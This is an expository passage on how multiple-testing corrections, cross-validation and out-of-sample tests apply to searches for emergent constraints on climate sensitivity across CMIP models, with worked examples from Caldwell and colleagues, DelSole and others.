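Suppose there are 24 independent models and one candidate has a correlation of 0.85 with ECS. Unrelated candidates would produce a correlation that strong in fewer than 1% of searches of this size. But this candidate would add only one to a count that averages 6 by chance, so the test would almost certainly not detect it. A test based on the strongest correlation would be much better at detecting a single strong predictor, because with 24 models the strongest correlation among 41,741 independent, unrelated candidates is typically about 0.75.

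A test of this kind is unlikely to find weaker relations. With 24 models, a candidate with a true correlation of 0.4 would show a correlation above 0.7 only about 2% of the time, so a hundred such candidates would add about two to the count. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would not help, because about 2,200 unrelated candidates would then pass by chance. Caldwell and colleagues describe weak but meaningful relations as "hidden under a mountain of chance correlations."

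This left them with the strong correlations, which they also had reason to distrust. A correlation of 0.7 accounts for about half of the variation in ECS. They argue that accepting such a correlation as real means accepting that one aspect of today's climate controls a dominant share of future warming, which they consider unlikely in such a complex system.

I think this argument goes a little too far. A strong observed correlation need not mean an equally strong true one. With 24 models, a candidate whose true correlation is 0.5 will have an observed correlation above 0.7 about 7% of the time. A candidate can also correlate with ECS without controlling it. In theory, for example, the temperature variability measure Ψ correlates with ECS only because both depend on how much extra heat the planet loses as it warms.

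The authors write that they do not mean to imply that CMIP5 has no skilful predictors, or that data mining has no place in climate science. They published their strongest correlations as leads for others to investigate, and to accept only if a convincing physical explanation is found. The best predictors on the list involve the Southern Ocean.

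## Corrections to the significance threshold and what they cost

A researcher who runs many tests can compensate by requiring a smaller p-value for each. For the 41,741 candidate predictors that Caldwell and colleagues tried on 28 models, the simplest correction raises the correlation needed for significance from 0.37 to about 0.78. A real predictor with a true correlation of 0.5 would then pass less than 1% of the time. Less strict corrections allow more false positives, and all of these corrections give wrong answers if the models are related but the p-values are calculated as if they were independent.

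### Two error rates

Suppose a researcher runs m tests and R of them come out significant. An unknown number V of those R results are false positives. The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one:

FWER = P(V ≥ 1)

The false discovery rate (FDR), which Benjamini and Hochberg defined in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (1995), is the expected share of false positives among the significant results:

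FDR = E(V/R), counting V/R as 0 when R = 0

Controlling the family-wise rate makes sense when a single false positive would spoil the conclusion, for example if a researcher intends to pick one predictor and publish an estimate of ECS from it. The false discovery rate suits screening. A company that tests many chemicals as possible drugs will test the promising ones again, so a few false positives do little harm. Benjamini and Hochberg point out that the false discovery rate still needs some control, because too many false leads would burden the second round of tests.

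An FDR of 5% is an average over many searches, and the share of false results in a particular list can be much higher. If no candidate is connected to the target, every significant result is false, so V/R is 1 when a search finds anything and 0 when it doesn't, and the FDR equals the family-wise error rate. Controlling the FDR at 5% then means that at least 95% of searches find nothing and the rest produce only false results. This could well be true of a search for predictors of ECS, since the number of strong correlations in the corrected field significance test was no greater than chance would explain.

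### Controlling the chance of any false positive

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 41,741 tests, keeping the family-wise error rate at 5% requires a p-value below 0.0000012, or about one in 835,000. The correction is valid even when the candidates are correlated, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are related.

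Holm's method, from 1979, gives the same guarantee and is slightly more generous:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), the next with 0.05/(m − 2), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. All the earlier ones are significant.

The gain is negligible in a very large search. After ten of 41,741 candidates have passed, the threshold is only 0.02% higher than Bonferroni's.

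Both methods are stricter than necessary when many candidates are near copies of one another. Westfall and Young's permutation test avoids this by using the data to find out how strong the best chance correlation tends to be:

1. Correlate every candidate with the target.
2. Shuffle the target's values among the models, leave the candidates unchanged, correlate them all again, and record only the strongest correlation in either direction.
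3. Repeat the shuffle many times, say 10,000.
4. For each candidate, find the share of shuffles whose strongest correlation was at least as strong as the candidate's real one. This is its corrected p-value. (Researchers usually add one to both counts, so that it cannot be zero.)

Caldwell and colleagues also left the candidates unchanged in their random runs, but they counted the correlations above 0.7. Recording the strongest correlation in each run instead lets researchers judge candidates individually. If the archive consisted of 3,000 groups of 14 identical candidates, the permutation test would require a correlation of about 0.72, compared with 0.78 for Bonferroni. A predictor with a true correlation of 0.5 would pass the permutation test about 4% of the time.

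### Controlling the share of false positives

Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure controls the FDR at a chosen level q:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the i-th smallest a threshold of q × i/m.
3. Find the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold. It and all the smaller ones are significant.

Here are ten invented p-values with q = 0.05, alongside Holm's thresholds for a family-wise rate of 5%.

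| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Holm threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 |
| 2 | 0.0052 | 0.010 | 0.0056 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.0063 |
| 4 | 0.017 | 0.020 | 0.0071 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.0083 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | 0.0100 |
| 7 | 0.12 | 0.035 | 0.0125 |
| 8 | 0.31 | 0.040 | 0.0167 |
| 9 | 0.58 | 0.045 | 0.0250 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.050 | 0.0500 |

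The fifth p-value is the last one below its Benjamini–Hochberg threshold, so the first five are significant. That includes the third, even though 0.016 is above its own threshold of 0.015. Holm's method stops at the third and keeps the first two. Bonferroni uses a threshold of 0.005 for all ten and keeps one. Without correction, six would pass.

If a researcher accepts every p-value up to some cutoff, the expected number of false positives is at most m times the cutoff. Dividing that number by the number of accepted results gives a rough upper estimate of the false share, and the procedure picks the largest cutoff that keeps this estimate at or below q. In a search of 41,741 candidates across 28 independent models, chance produces an average of 1.4 correlations above 0.7. With q set at 5%, correlations of 0.7 would be significant if at least 29 candidates reached that level, because 1.4 is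 about 5% of 29. For a correlation of 0.5 to be significant, about 5,600 candidates would have to be at least that strong.

Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent tests. Benjamini and Yekutieli later published a version that holds under any kind of dependence, which replaces q with

q / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m)

For ten tests the divisor is 2.93, and only the smallest p-value in the table would pass. For 41,741 tests the divisor is 11.2, so if only one candidate stood out, its p-value would have to be 11 times smaller than the Bonferroni threshold.

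Ventura and colleagues compared the methods on trends in winter storms at 3,024 locations. Without correction, 941 locations were significant. Of these, the original Benjamini–Hochberg procedure kept 338, the version that allows any dependence kept 36, and Bonferroni kept 19. They then simulated maps with known trends and various amounts of correlation between locations. The original procedure kept the false discovery rate below 5% even when locations 1,000 km apart had a correlation of about 0.9. They recommended it for climate data and called the version that allows any dependence too conservative to be useful.

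Their result is reassuring for maps, but an archive of climate variables can contain many near copies of one predictor. Suppose it contains 1,000 near copies of one real predictor, all strongly correlated with ECS. The procedure counts 1,000 true discoveries, which leaves room for about 50 false ones at a 5% rate. If those 50 all differ from one another, the researcher has 51 apparent relations, of which one is real. On a map, the 1,000 copies would form a visible patch, and few people would count them as separate findings. That mistake is easier to make with a table of variables, seasons and height levels.

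### Why none of this repairs related models

All these corrections start from p-values or from shuffled data, and both can be wrong when models share code. The Bonferroni cutoff of 0.78 lets through the intended average of 0.05 unrelated candidates per search only if the 28 models are independent. If they carry as much information as 24 independent models, the average is about 0.34. If they carry as much as 20, it is 2.4, and if they carry as much as 14, it is 46, roughly 900 times the intended number.

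A researcher could instead calculate the p-values using the smaller, effective number of independent models. If that number were 20, the Bonferroni correction would require a correlation of 0.86, and a true correlation of 0.5 would pass less than 0.2% of the time. But estimates of the effective number vary so widely that the corrected threshold would be a guess.

The permutation test has a similar weakness. Shuffling ECS freely gives two nearly identical models unrelated values, which undermined the first test by Caldwell and colleagues. A valid shuffle must keep each model family together. It could average each family into a single data point and shuffle the averages, or it could swap ECS values between whole families of the same size, so that a pair of related models always receives the values of another pair. Both methods leave fewer possible arrangements. Six families of equal size can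 be rearranged in only 720 ways, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/720.

Either option also requires a list of families that are independent of one another. Pennell and Reichler's results suggest that their independence is doubtful, because removing close relatives from the archive hardly changed how much the remaining models had in common.

A recent study of ECS shows how much could depend on this. Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Finite-Response Complementarity in Fluctuation Constraints on Climate Sensitivity*, returned to the temperature variability measure Ψ, whose correlation with ECS is only 0.40 in their 23 CMIP6 models. They estimated each model's warming 55 years after a doubling of carbon dioxide and asked whether it accounts for the part of ECS that Ψ misses. After they removed the part of each that Ψ explains, the correlation between this warming and ECS was 0.59 in CMIP6, with a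 p-value of 0.0029 from 50,000 random reassignments across models.

The shuffles treated all 23 models as interchangeable. If those models carry only as much information as 15 independent ones, a correlation of 0.59 has a p-value of about 0.02. That is still below 0.05, but correcting for other tests could more easily raise it above that threshold. In 18 CMIP5 models, the correlation between the same two variables was only 0.15.

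### What a strict threshold costs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a relation that really exists. To calculate it for a correlation, it helps to convert r to Fisher's scale:

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

On Fisher's scale, sample correlations are distributed almost normally around the true value, with a standard deviation of about 1/√(M − 3), which is 0.2 for M = 28 models. The Bonferroni cutoff for 41,741 candidates is a correlation of 0.776, which becomes 1.04 on this scale, while a true correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.55. To pass the cutoff, the sample correlation therefore has to be at least about 2.4 standard deviations above the true one. The exact distribution gives a 0.9% probability of this.

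The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of candidates, assuming 28 independent models and a family-wise rate of 5%.

| Candidates | Correlation required | Power if the true correlation is 0.5 | Power if it is 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.37 | 80% | 99% |
| 20 | 0.55 | 39% | 91% |
| 100 | 0.61 | 21% | 79% |
| 1,700 | 0.70 | 6% | 51% |
| 41,741 | 0.78 | 0.9% | 22% |

If researchers use theory to cut the list to 20 candidates before looking at the correlations, the chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 rises from 0.9% to 39%. They might discard the good predictor, but the shorter list still gives them a better chance of finding it as long as the probability that the list contains it is more than about 2.3%, or one in 43. *Emergent Constraints on Climate-Carbon Cycle Feedbacks* likewise urges researchers to let theory lead the search because of the dangers of data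 mining. Caldwell and colleagues go further and say that an ordinary t test is enough when a physical explanation prompted the test.

The order of theory and testing matters, because someone who computes all 41,741 correlations, picks the best 20 and then finds a theory for each has still run 41,741 tests.

Adding models would also help. Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 with 80% power takes about 110 independent models in a search of 41,741 candidates, and just over 50 in a search of 20. Neither number is realistic for a single round of CMIP because the models are so closely related.

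A strict threshold also makes the predictors that pass it look even stronger than they are. A predictor with a true correlation of 0.5 accounts for 25% of the variation in ECS, but it can pass the Bonferroni test only in a sample where it appears to account for at least 60%. An interval for the Earth's ECS based on that fit would be far too narrow, even though the relation is real and the researcher corrected for every test.

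### How climate scientists use corrections

Ventura and colleagues trace one adjusted threshold in climate research back to 1914. Daniel Wilks, an atmospheric scientist, argued in 2006 that controlling the false discovery rate was a better way to judge maps than counting significant locations. In *The Stippling Shows Statistically Significant Gridpoints* (2016), he complained that most papers still tested each location separately and marked whatever passed. Chance results on a map tend to form coherent patches, which tempt researchers to invent physical explanations. Wilks recommends controlling the false discovery rate partly because the method is easy to compute and only modestly sensitive to correlation between locations.

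Some recent map studies follow this advice. *Recent increase in near-perpendicular tropical cyclone landfall fraction projected to emerge* (2026) applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to every location it analyses. *Regional drying over the Western U.S. driven by enhanced atmospheric subsidence* uses a false discovery rate criterion for its maps of trends and correlations.

*Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies* (2026), a study of schemes to cool the planet with reflective particles, applies Holm's method to ten statistical models specified in advance and Benjamini–Hochberg to 20 exploratory ones. Within each model, it compares the highest accuracy in any year with the highest accuracy in each of 10,000 randomised runs, so that picking the best year does not produce a false positive.

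Formal corrections seem to be much rarer in research on emergent constraints, where authors usually judge each correlation separately. In *Emergent Constraints on Regional Cloud Feedbacks*, Lutsko, Popp and colleagues (2021) looked for links between the natural variability of clouds and their response to warming in five regions. They marked 16 of the 40 correlations in their table for 21 CMIP6 models as significant at the 5% level. Chance would produce two on average. A Bonferroni correction for 40 tests requires an r² of about 0.43, which removes every correlation outside the tropics and keeps five or six of the eight tropical ones. This agrees well with the authors' own judgement, since they relied mainly on the tropical relation, which also holds in CMIP5, and warned that the others changed between model generations.

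Chen, Cescatti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent constraints on the hydrological impacts of land use and land cover*, found a correlation of 0.93 across 12 models between how plants divide the heat they give off and how land use affects evaporation. If the models are independent, this correlation would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for about 4,500 tests. They repeated the analysis in 44 regions and judged each one separately. Even if there were no real relationship in any region, about two of the 44 would pass at the 5% level by chance, so the regional results deserve more caution than the global one.

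The number of comparisons is harder to count in Stevenson, Deser and colleagues (2026), *Present-day tropical precipitation and cloud feedbacks determine future equatorial Pacific trends*. They correlated present-day rainfall at every point on a map with each model's future change in Pacific temperatures. They chose the central Pacific for their constraint because the correlation there was large, then reported that the fitted relation was highly significant. A p-value for the final fit does not account for the search of the map, but a permutation test could if it repeated the choice of region in every shuffle. They also give a detailed physical mechanism involving clouds, the kind of support that Williamson and colleagues recommend in their review when they warn about chance correlations.

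### The case against correcting

Some researchers think these corrections do more harm than good. *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*, a 1990 paper by the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman, argued that scientists should not be so afraid of false leads that they miss real ones. The power calculation partly supports this objection, because a correction that rejects 99% of moderately good predictors is a poor tool for exploration. It also penalises a team that tests widely and reports everything.

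Another objection is that nobody can say which tests belong together. The "family" in the family-wise error rate could be one table, one paper or every constraint on ECS ever tried. *Wintertime Cross-correlational Structures between Sea Surface Temperature Anomaly and Atmospheric-and-Oceanic Fields* (2025) had to choose families before applying Benjamini–Hochberg to thousands of tests. For one of its measures, it treats all the locations at each time scale as a separate family, though a single family covering all the time scales would have been just as easy to defend.

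The choice of family can matter. If Caldwell and colleagues had treated each of their 48 variables as a separate family of about 870 candidates, Bonferroni would have required a correlation of 0.68. Each family would have had at most a 5% chance of a false positive, but the whole search could have produced up to 2.4 false positives on average. The exact size of a large family makes little difference. Doubling the number of candidates from 41,741 raises the required correlation only from 0.78 to 0.79. Uncertainty about the family is therefore a weak reason to make no correction, which amounts to assuming that every family has one member.

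Frane replies to the critics that researchers dislike corrections because corrections reduce power, and restoring it requires larger samples. Given the constant pressure to publish significant results, the popularity of arguments against correcting is unsurprising. Frane also warns that controlling the false discovery rate is not a general substitute for controlling the family-wise rate. *Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives* (2021) makes the opposite criticism, that corrections are too weak in practice. They certainly cannot account for tests that go unreported.

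Rothman's objection is strongest when a search produces a list of leads, like the one Caldwell and colleagues published. A lenient false discovery rate of perhaps 20% would be adequate for such a list. The objection is much weaker when a researcher uses the best predictor from the search to narrow the range of ECS. In that case, the researcher has to account for the search or test the predictor on new models.

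## Testing a selected predictor on models that played no part in selecting it

An out-of-sample test checks a predictor on models that nobody used to choose it or to fit its line. Finding models that are really new is the main difficulty, but the size of the original search no longer matters because only one predictor is being tested. Across 23 new, independent models, that predictor needs a correlation of 0.41 to pass at the 5% level. A predictor with a true correlation of 0.5 would pass about 70% of the time, compared with less than 1% under the Bonferroni correction for 41,741 candidates.

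### Why choosing first spoils cross-validation

Cross-validation is the usual way to test a fitted line without collecting more data. In its leave-one-out form, a researcher sets one model aside, fits the line to the others, predicts the missing model's ECS, and repeats this until every model has had a turn. Applied to a search, it often goes like this:

1. Correlate every candidate with ECS across all 28 models, and keep the best.
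2. Set one model aside, and fit a line for the chosen predictor to the other 27.
3. Predict the ECS of the missing model and record the error.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each model, and average the errors.

This is wrong, because the choice in step 1 used all 28 models. The predictor won partly because it happened to fit the model that the researcher later sets aside. The correct order is:

1. Set one model aside.
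2. Correlate every candidate with ECS across the other 27, and keep the best.
3. Fit the line to those 27, predict the missing model, and record the error.
4. Repeat all of this for each model, including the search, and average the errors.

Suppose there are 1,000 candidate predictors, all random numbers. The best will typically have a correlation of about 0.6 with ECS across the 28 models, so it seems to account for about 37% of the variation. The wrong procedure gives a squared error about 32% smaller than guessing the average of the other models, so it removes very little of the predictor's apparent skill. Tippett likewise warns in *Pitfalls of statistical forecasting* that cross-validation only slightly reduces the high correlations that screening finds. The correct procedure gives a squared error about 40% larger than guessing the average, because the fitted line has a steep but meaningless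 slope that pushes each prediction away from the average.

The standard textbook example is in *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman. Stanford's course notes *K-fold cross-validation* adapt it to 200 people and 1,000 gene measurements, where a coin flip decides who has cancer. Someone picks the 20 most significant genes using all 200 people, then runs ten-fold cross-validation on a classifier that uses those 20 genes. The notes report an error rate of 3%, although no method can do better than about 50%. Repeating the selection within each round raises the estimate to about 50%.

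The 3% looks too low for that design, which should give an apparent error nearer 20%, though either figure would badly mislead a doctor. The 3% probably comes from the textbook's own simulation, which was more extreme: it had 50 samples and selected 100 of 5,000 measurements.

The correct procedure may pick a different predictor in each round, so its result measures how well the search works rather than how good any one predictor is. The test also covers only the choices that the researcher repeats in each round, which excludes a region or season chosen after looking at all the models. Hastie and his co-authors make an exception for filters that ignore the target, such as keeping the 1,000 candidates that vary most, which need not be repeated in each round. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (2019) argues that even these filters can bias the result.

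### Artificial skill in monsoon forecasts

Seasonal forecasters face a similar problem, but their data points are years rather than models. They have perhaps 50 to 150 years of records and thousands of possible predictors. Timothy DelSole and Jagadish Shukla (2009) analyzed the resulting artificial skill, and DelSole's *Pitfalls of Statistical Prediction* (2010) demonstrated it with forecasts of India's summer rainfall.

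DelSole mapped how strongly sea surface temperature at each location correlated with the rainfall from 1950 to 1989, with one map for January to March and another for April to June. He then scored each year by how closely its temperatures resembled each map, and used the two scores as predictors. Together they accounted for 74% of the variation in rainfall, with a p-value of about one in 60 billion. They also appeared to work in cross-validation. But for 1990 to 2006, years he had not used to make the maps, the forecasts had a correlation of −0.12 with the actual rainfall.

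The maps already contained information about the outcome, so the scores are not ordinary predictors. In a related check, DelSole paired the rainfall with randomly chosen temperature fields. The real pairing gave an R² of 0.39 and three random pairings gave 0.31, 0.28 and 0.32, so most of the apparent fit came from the method.

He also generated 200 random series and kept the one that correlated best with the rainfall, at 0.38 over 57 years. Leaving out one year at a time hardly changes a line fitted to 57 points, so this series also passes the leave-one-out test. By the same arithmetic as for the 28 models, its squared error would appear about 11% smaller than the error from guessing the average.

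DelSole then compared random predictors with the ones India's meteorological department had used in its May 2006 forecast. A regression on the best six of 200 random series had cross-validated errors similar to those of the real forecasting model. He concluded that, after accounting for the screening of predictors, the measured skill of some operational forecasts was consistent with no skill. Those forecasts may still have had some skill, but their cross-validation scores were no evidence of it.

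He advises choosing predictors on physical grounds, or limiting their number in advance to perhaps a tenth of the number of independent samples. For an archive equivalent to 24 independent climate models, the limit would be two predictors. Another option is to keep every predictor and use a method such as ridge regression, which pulls all the slopes towards zero so that no single predictor dominates because of a chance correlation.

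### What different holdouts can detect

Even the correct form of leave-one-out testing assumes that the omitted model is unrelated to the rest. Suppose an archive holds seven independent models, each entered four times. The best of 1,000 random candidate predictors will typically correlate with ECS at about 0.95. When a researcher leaves out one entry, its three copies stay in the search. The selected predictor fits those copies, so it also appears to predict the omitted entry.

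Leaving out a whole family at a time fixes this case because it removes all four copies before the search begins, and the random predictors then fail as they should. However, there are only seven rounds, and each search has only six independent models. Like the permutation test, this method also requires a reliable list of independent families.

Dropping a group of models can change a correlation a great deal even when the models are not a family. In their 2017 evaluation of 19 published constraints on ECS, Caldwell and colleagues first used only the CMIP5 models that passed an accuracy check in one of their calculations, and later added the rest. The correlations for 17 constraints barely changed. But the correlation for one based on how low clouds respond to sea surface temperature weakened from −0.63 to −0.29, and the correlation for another based on how shallow tropical clouds are rose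 from 0.05 to 0.38.

The most convincing holdout is the next round of CMIP. Its models did not exist when researchers searched the older ones, so it protects against all of those searches, including unreported ones. Caldwell and colleagues consider a relation that persists from one round to the next unlikely to be an accident. They add that the rounds are not completely independent, because the CMIP5 models are modified versions of earlier ones. A chance correlation can therefore survive if it depends on features carried over from the earlier models.

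A real relation can also fail such a test. Caldwell and colleagues note that a process first included in CMIP5 could create a relation that CMIP3 lacked. Or every modelling group might adjust its model to match the observation behind a successful constraint, leaving no spread in the predictor. They thought neither was likely for the 19 constraints they studied, so they treated failure in a new round of models as evidence against a constraint.

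The other drawback is that a new round of climate models takes years, whereas new language models appear every few months. Researchers could instead search for a predictor using half of today's models and test the winner on the other half, but this makes the search much worse. Across 14 independent models, the best of 41,741 unrelated candidates typically has a correlation of about 0.89. A predictor with a true correlation of 0.5 would almost never beat that, so researchers would usually be using the second half to test a predictor that did well by chance.

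### A humidity predictor that failed in CMIP5

Fasullo and Trenberth (2012), in *A less cloudy future*, proposed on physical grounds that the humidity of the tropical and subtropical atmosphere could constrain ECS. Humidity, cloud and reflected sunlight vary together through the seasons, and the same pattern appears in the models as the climate warms. The dryness of a model's subtropics in today's climate might therefore indicate how much cloud the model will lose.

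According to Caldwell and colleagues, Fasullo and Trenberth took each CMIP3 model's average May-to-August relative humidity from 1980 to 2000 and correlated it with ECS at every latitude and height. They then picked the two regions with the largest correlations. One was a dry zone in the middle of the atmosphere between about 8.5° and 20° south, where the correlation across 16 models was −0.81. The other was a moist zone lower in the atmosphere near the equator, where the correlation was 0.65.

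The models with strong dry and moist zones best matched satellite measurements, and those models had high sensitivities. According to the commentary on RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, the implied ECS was around 4 °C, and the study did not directly link humidity to the cloud feedback, the effect of changing clouds on further warming.

In a single test across 16 independent models, chance would produce a correlation at least as strong as −0.81 about once in 7,000 tries. If the 16 models carried only as much information as ten independent ones, it would be about once in 220. A map of latitudes and heights also offers many correlations to choose from, which makes it more likely that at least one will be this strong by chance.

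A press release from UCAR, the university consortium that runs the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, said that the next generation of models behaved similarly in a preliminary analysis, which Fasullo and Trenberth had included in a supplement. Caldwell and colleagues later calculated the correlations for exactly the same two regions in both rounds:

| Region | Original, 16 CMIP3 models | Recalculated, 9 CMIP3 models | New test, 23 CMIP5 models |
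| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dry zone | −0.81 | −0.78 | −0.26 |
| Moist zone | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.15 |

The CMIP3 correlations held up when recalculated, so a difference in method is unlikely to explain the failure in CMIP5. The new values are also consistent with Fasullo and Trenberth's own supplement. Its map for the CMIP5 models broadly resembles the one for CMIP3, but the positive correlation in the moist zone has vanished, and the negative correlation in the dry zone is weaker and closer to the ground. The correlations for the regions fixed in advance showed very little agreement between CMIP3 and CMIP5, although someone comparing the two maps by eye could easily see agreement.

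Caldwell and colleagues called the two regions "almost certainly spurious", but left open the possibility that humidity across the whole tropics might still be a useful predictor. The evidence against a strong relation is solid. If the true correlation for the dry zone were −0.8, 23 independent models would almost never give one as weak as −0.26. If it were −0.5, they would do so about 10% of the time, so the test could have missed a modest relation, though one much weaker than the original paper reported.

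Nowack and Watson-Parris list several studies in which other constraints weakened or vanished between CMIP3 and CMIP5, or between CMIP5 and CMIP6. Some constraints held up better. One from 2008, based on the contrast in cloudiness between the tropics and the southern midlatitudes, had a correlation of −0.82 across 18 CMIP3 models and −0.60 across 27 CMIP5 models.

### Relations that hold across models but not for the Earth

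A relation that passes a test on new models is unlikely to be an accident. It may still not apply to the Earth, because all the models could share the same simplification.

Suppose that every model calculates its clouds using the same formula with one uncertain number, p. An observable quantity x equals p, and a model's ECS is 2 + p, so x predicts ECS perfectly across the models. If satellites measure x = 1, the estimate for the Earth is 3 K. But if the real climate has another process that adds 1 K to ECS without affecting x, the true value is 4 K. New models that use the same formula will fall exactly on the old line, so testing the predictor on them cannot reveal the missing process. Adding more of them only makes the estimate look more certain.

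*The potential for structural errors in emergent constraints* (Sanderson, Pendergrass and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar, real case. Climate scientists sometimes run one model many times with different values for its uncertain parameters. In 2005, Piani and others searched a very large set of such runs for patterns that correlated with climate sensitivity. The set was so large that chance correlations were not a serious concern. Yet the relations they found gave inaccurate predictions of climate sensitivity in the CMIP models, which differ in the formulas they use. Caldwell and colleagues cite other studies with the same outcome, including Masson and Knutti's 2013 study on screening predictors of climate sensitivity.

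Strong relations are easy to find in a set of runs like this because the observable and the future warming depend on the same few parameters. Sanderson and colleagues add that researchers can find many such relations at once, but that no version of the model satisfies them all. Adjusting parameters cannot remove an error in the model's formulas.

A relation found in a single model can be tested on the more varied CMIP archive, but there is no more varied collection for testing a relation found across the CMIP models themselves. Researchers normally take a stronger correlation as better evidence, but Sanderson and colleagues suggest that a strong relation across CMIP may be a sign that the models represent a process in too few different ways. A strong relation can also appear when every model has the physics right.

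Sanderson and colleagues think the danger is smallest when a constraint uses past and future quantities of the same kind, for example when past warming predicts future warming under steadily rising greenhouse gases. An error in a model's past trend will probably persist, whatever its cause. A constraint based on one process, such as the behaviour of shallow clouds, depends much more on whether the models represent that process properly. A constraint that uses the response to one influence to predict the response to another can fail in additional ways. They recommend combining several kinds of evidence rather than relying on any single constraint. Nobody can quantify how much protection this gives, because the different kinds of evidence may share the same errors.

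### Learning from months within each model

Nowack and Watson-Parris propose a different design that avoids fitting a line across models. In controlling-factor analysis, the researcher learns how a quantity such as cloud cover responds to its surroundings from month to month, and does this separately in each model. If that response stays the same as the climate warms, it can also predict the long-term change. The procedure has five steps:

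1. Choose the quantity to predict, y, and a set of conditions, X, that physical knowledge suggests control it.
2. In each model, fit a function f that predicts y from X, using only simulated data for the historical period. Fit another function to real observations in the same way.
3. Test each function on historical years left out of the fit.
4. Feed each model's own future changes in X into its function, and compare the predicted change in y with the change that the model simulates.
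5. Put each model's future changes in X into the function fitted to observations. This gives a range of predictions for the Earth, which the researcher widens to allow for the errors found in step 4.

Twenty years of monthly data give 240 points within each model, so the number of models no longer limits the sample, although neighbouring months are not fully independent. More importantly, step 4 tests each function against the simulated future, which was not used to fit it.

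Their main example comes from a 2021 study by Ceppi and Nowack, who predicted how clouds alter the flow of sunlight and heat at each location. Their predictors were conditions across a surrounding window of 105° of longitude by 55° of latitude. On a grid of 5° cells, this window would have 231 values for each condition, so two conditions would supply 462 predictors, more than the 240 months in 20 years of data. An ordinary regression could then fit the data perfectly without capturing any real relationship, so they used ridge regression.

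They tested the functions on simulations with quadrupled carbon dioxide and added up the results over the globe. Across 52 CMIP models, the predicted and simulated cloud feedbacks had a correlation of 0.87, so the predictions accounted for about 76% of the variation between models. To estimate the Earth's cloud feedback, they combined each of four functions fitted to observations with each of the 52 models' future conditions, which gave 208 predictions. They then widened the range to allow for prediction error.

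Researchers could still search over some choices. Ceppi and Nowack used five conditions to predict historical variations but only two for the final constraint: surface temperature and a measure of how strongly a layer of warm air caps the air below. Nowack and Watson-Parris explain that these two drive most of the response to warming, and describe the choice of conditions as crucial. A researcher could also vary the window size, the period, the type of regression or the measure of cloud. Someone who tried many versions and reported the one with the best result in step 4 would be screening again, as in the wrong form of cross-validation. A simple safeguard would be to make these choices on CMIP5 models and report the result for CMIP6.

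In the cloud example, this kind of search could not plausibly explain the result. Five conditions can form only 31 combinations. Even if the 52 models counted as only 15 independent models, unrelated predictions would reach a correlation of 0.87 about once in 40,000 tries. Searching could still have made the method look somewhat more accurate than it is.

Errors shared by all the models are a bigger worry. Step 4 shows that a relation learned from the past holds in futures simulated by climate models. If real clouds respond differently at temperatures not yet observed, and none of the models simulates this, the test will not detect it. Nowack and Watson-Parris also acknowledge that the method corrects only how clouds respond to their surroundings. Projections of those surroundings, such as the pattern of ocean warming, still come from the models and differ between them.

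## Unrecorded searches and the appeal to a physical reason

Caldwell and colleagues could correct for their search because they ran it by computer and knew it covered 41,741 candidates. Most published predictors of ECS come from people who tried an unknown number of ideas, so nobody can work out how strict the threshold should have been. Many climate scientists ask for a physical reason for the correlation instead. A reason protects well against chance results if it came before the correlation and specified how to measure the predictor, but a theory rarely settles every choice in an analysis.

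### Searches that nobody counts

A single team can search through many versions of a test without meaning to. To test whether tropical cloudiness predicts ECS, it has to choose a region, a season, a period and a way of removing trends. Five regions, four seasons and three ways of treating the data make 60 versions. With 28 independent models, the best of 60 unrelated versions would typically show a correlation of about 0.45, which would look significant against the single-test threshold of 0.37. Real versions overlap, so the inflation is smaller, but a paper usually reports only one version.

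The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this problem the garden of forking paths. They pointed out that it can arise even if the team doesn't try all 60 versions. If the team looks at the data, picks a region that seems sensible, and would have picked another if the data had looked different, the p-value is too small, even though the team can honestly say that it ran one test.

In their 2020 review, Williamson and colleagues warn about the more deliberate form, p-hacking, in which researchers adjust an analysis until the p-value is low. They might switch to a one-sided test, or stop collecting data as soon as the result is significant. Rainfall gives researchers many measures to try, because a predictor could use anything from short cloudbursts to averages over decades.

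A field can also search through many predictors without anyone planning it. If 100 teams each test one worthless predictor and only the five or so with significant results publish, the literature will contain no record of the other 95 tests. In their 2017 evaluation of 19 published constraints, Caldwell and colleagues argue that this happens unconsciously, because scientists report strong correlations and don't report the ideas that failed. One scientist told Williamson and Sansom by email that "nobody publishes an emergent constraint that doesn't correlate".

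The published record fits that remark. 18 of the 19 constraints pass a lenient t test at the 10% level in their original data. That could also happen if climate scientists were very good at guessing which predictors work, but the results on new models make this less likely. Caldwell and colleagues tested five constraints on a new round of CMIP, and by their count the strong correlation disappeared in four. Five is a small sample, though, and changes in the models may account for some of the failures.

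### The argument from physics

In 2014, Caldwell and colleagues argued roughly as follows:

1. With so few models and so many variables, chance produces very strong correlations.
2. A strong correlation is therefore not enough to establish a real relation.
3. If a physical explanation prompted the test, an ordinary t test is sufficient.
4. If the correlation came first, as in data mining, statistics can do much less to separate real relations from accidents.
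5. A constraint therefore needs a convincing physical explanation.

The claims about chance follow from the arithmetic in earlier sections. The conclusion is weaker because it requires a physical explanation without specifying when someone must have thought of it. An explanation proposed after the search does not reduce the number of relations tested, so it can help only by making the relation more plausible in its own right.

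In 2017, Caldwell and colleagues put even more weight on explanations. They recommended relying on an "undeniable physical explanation" instead of formal significance tests, because researchers can rarely say honestly how many attempts preceded a success. Researchers would still need a way to judge which explanations are undeniable.

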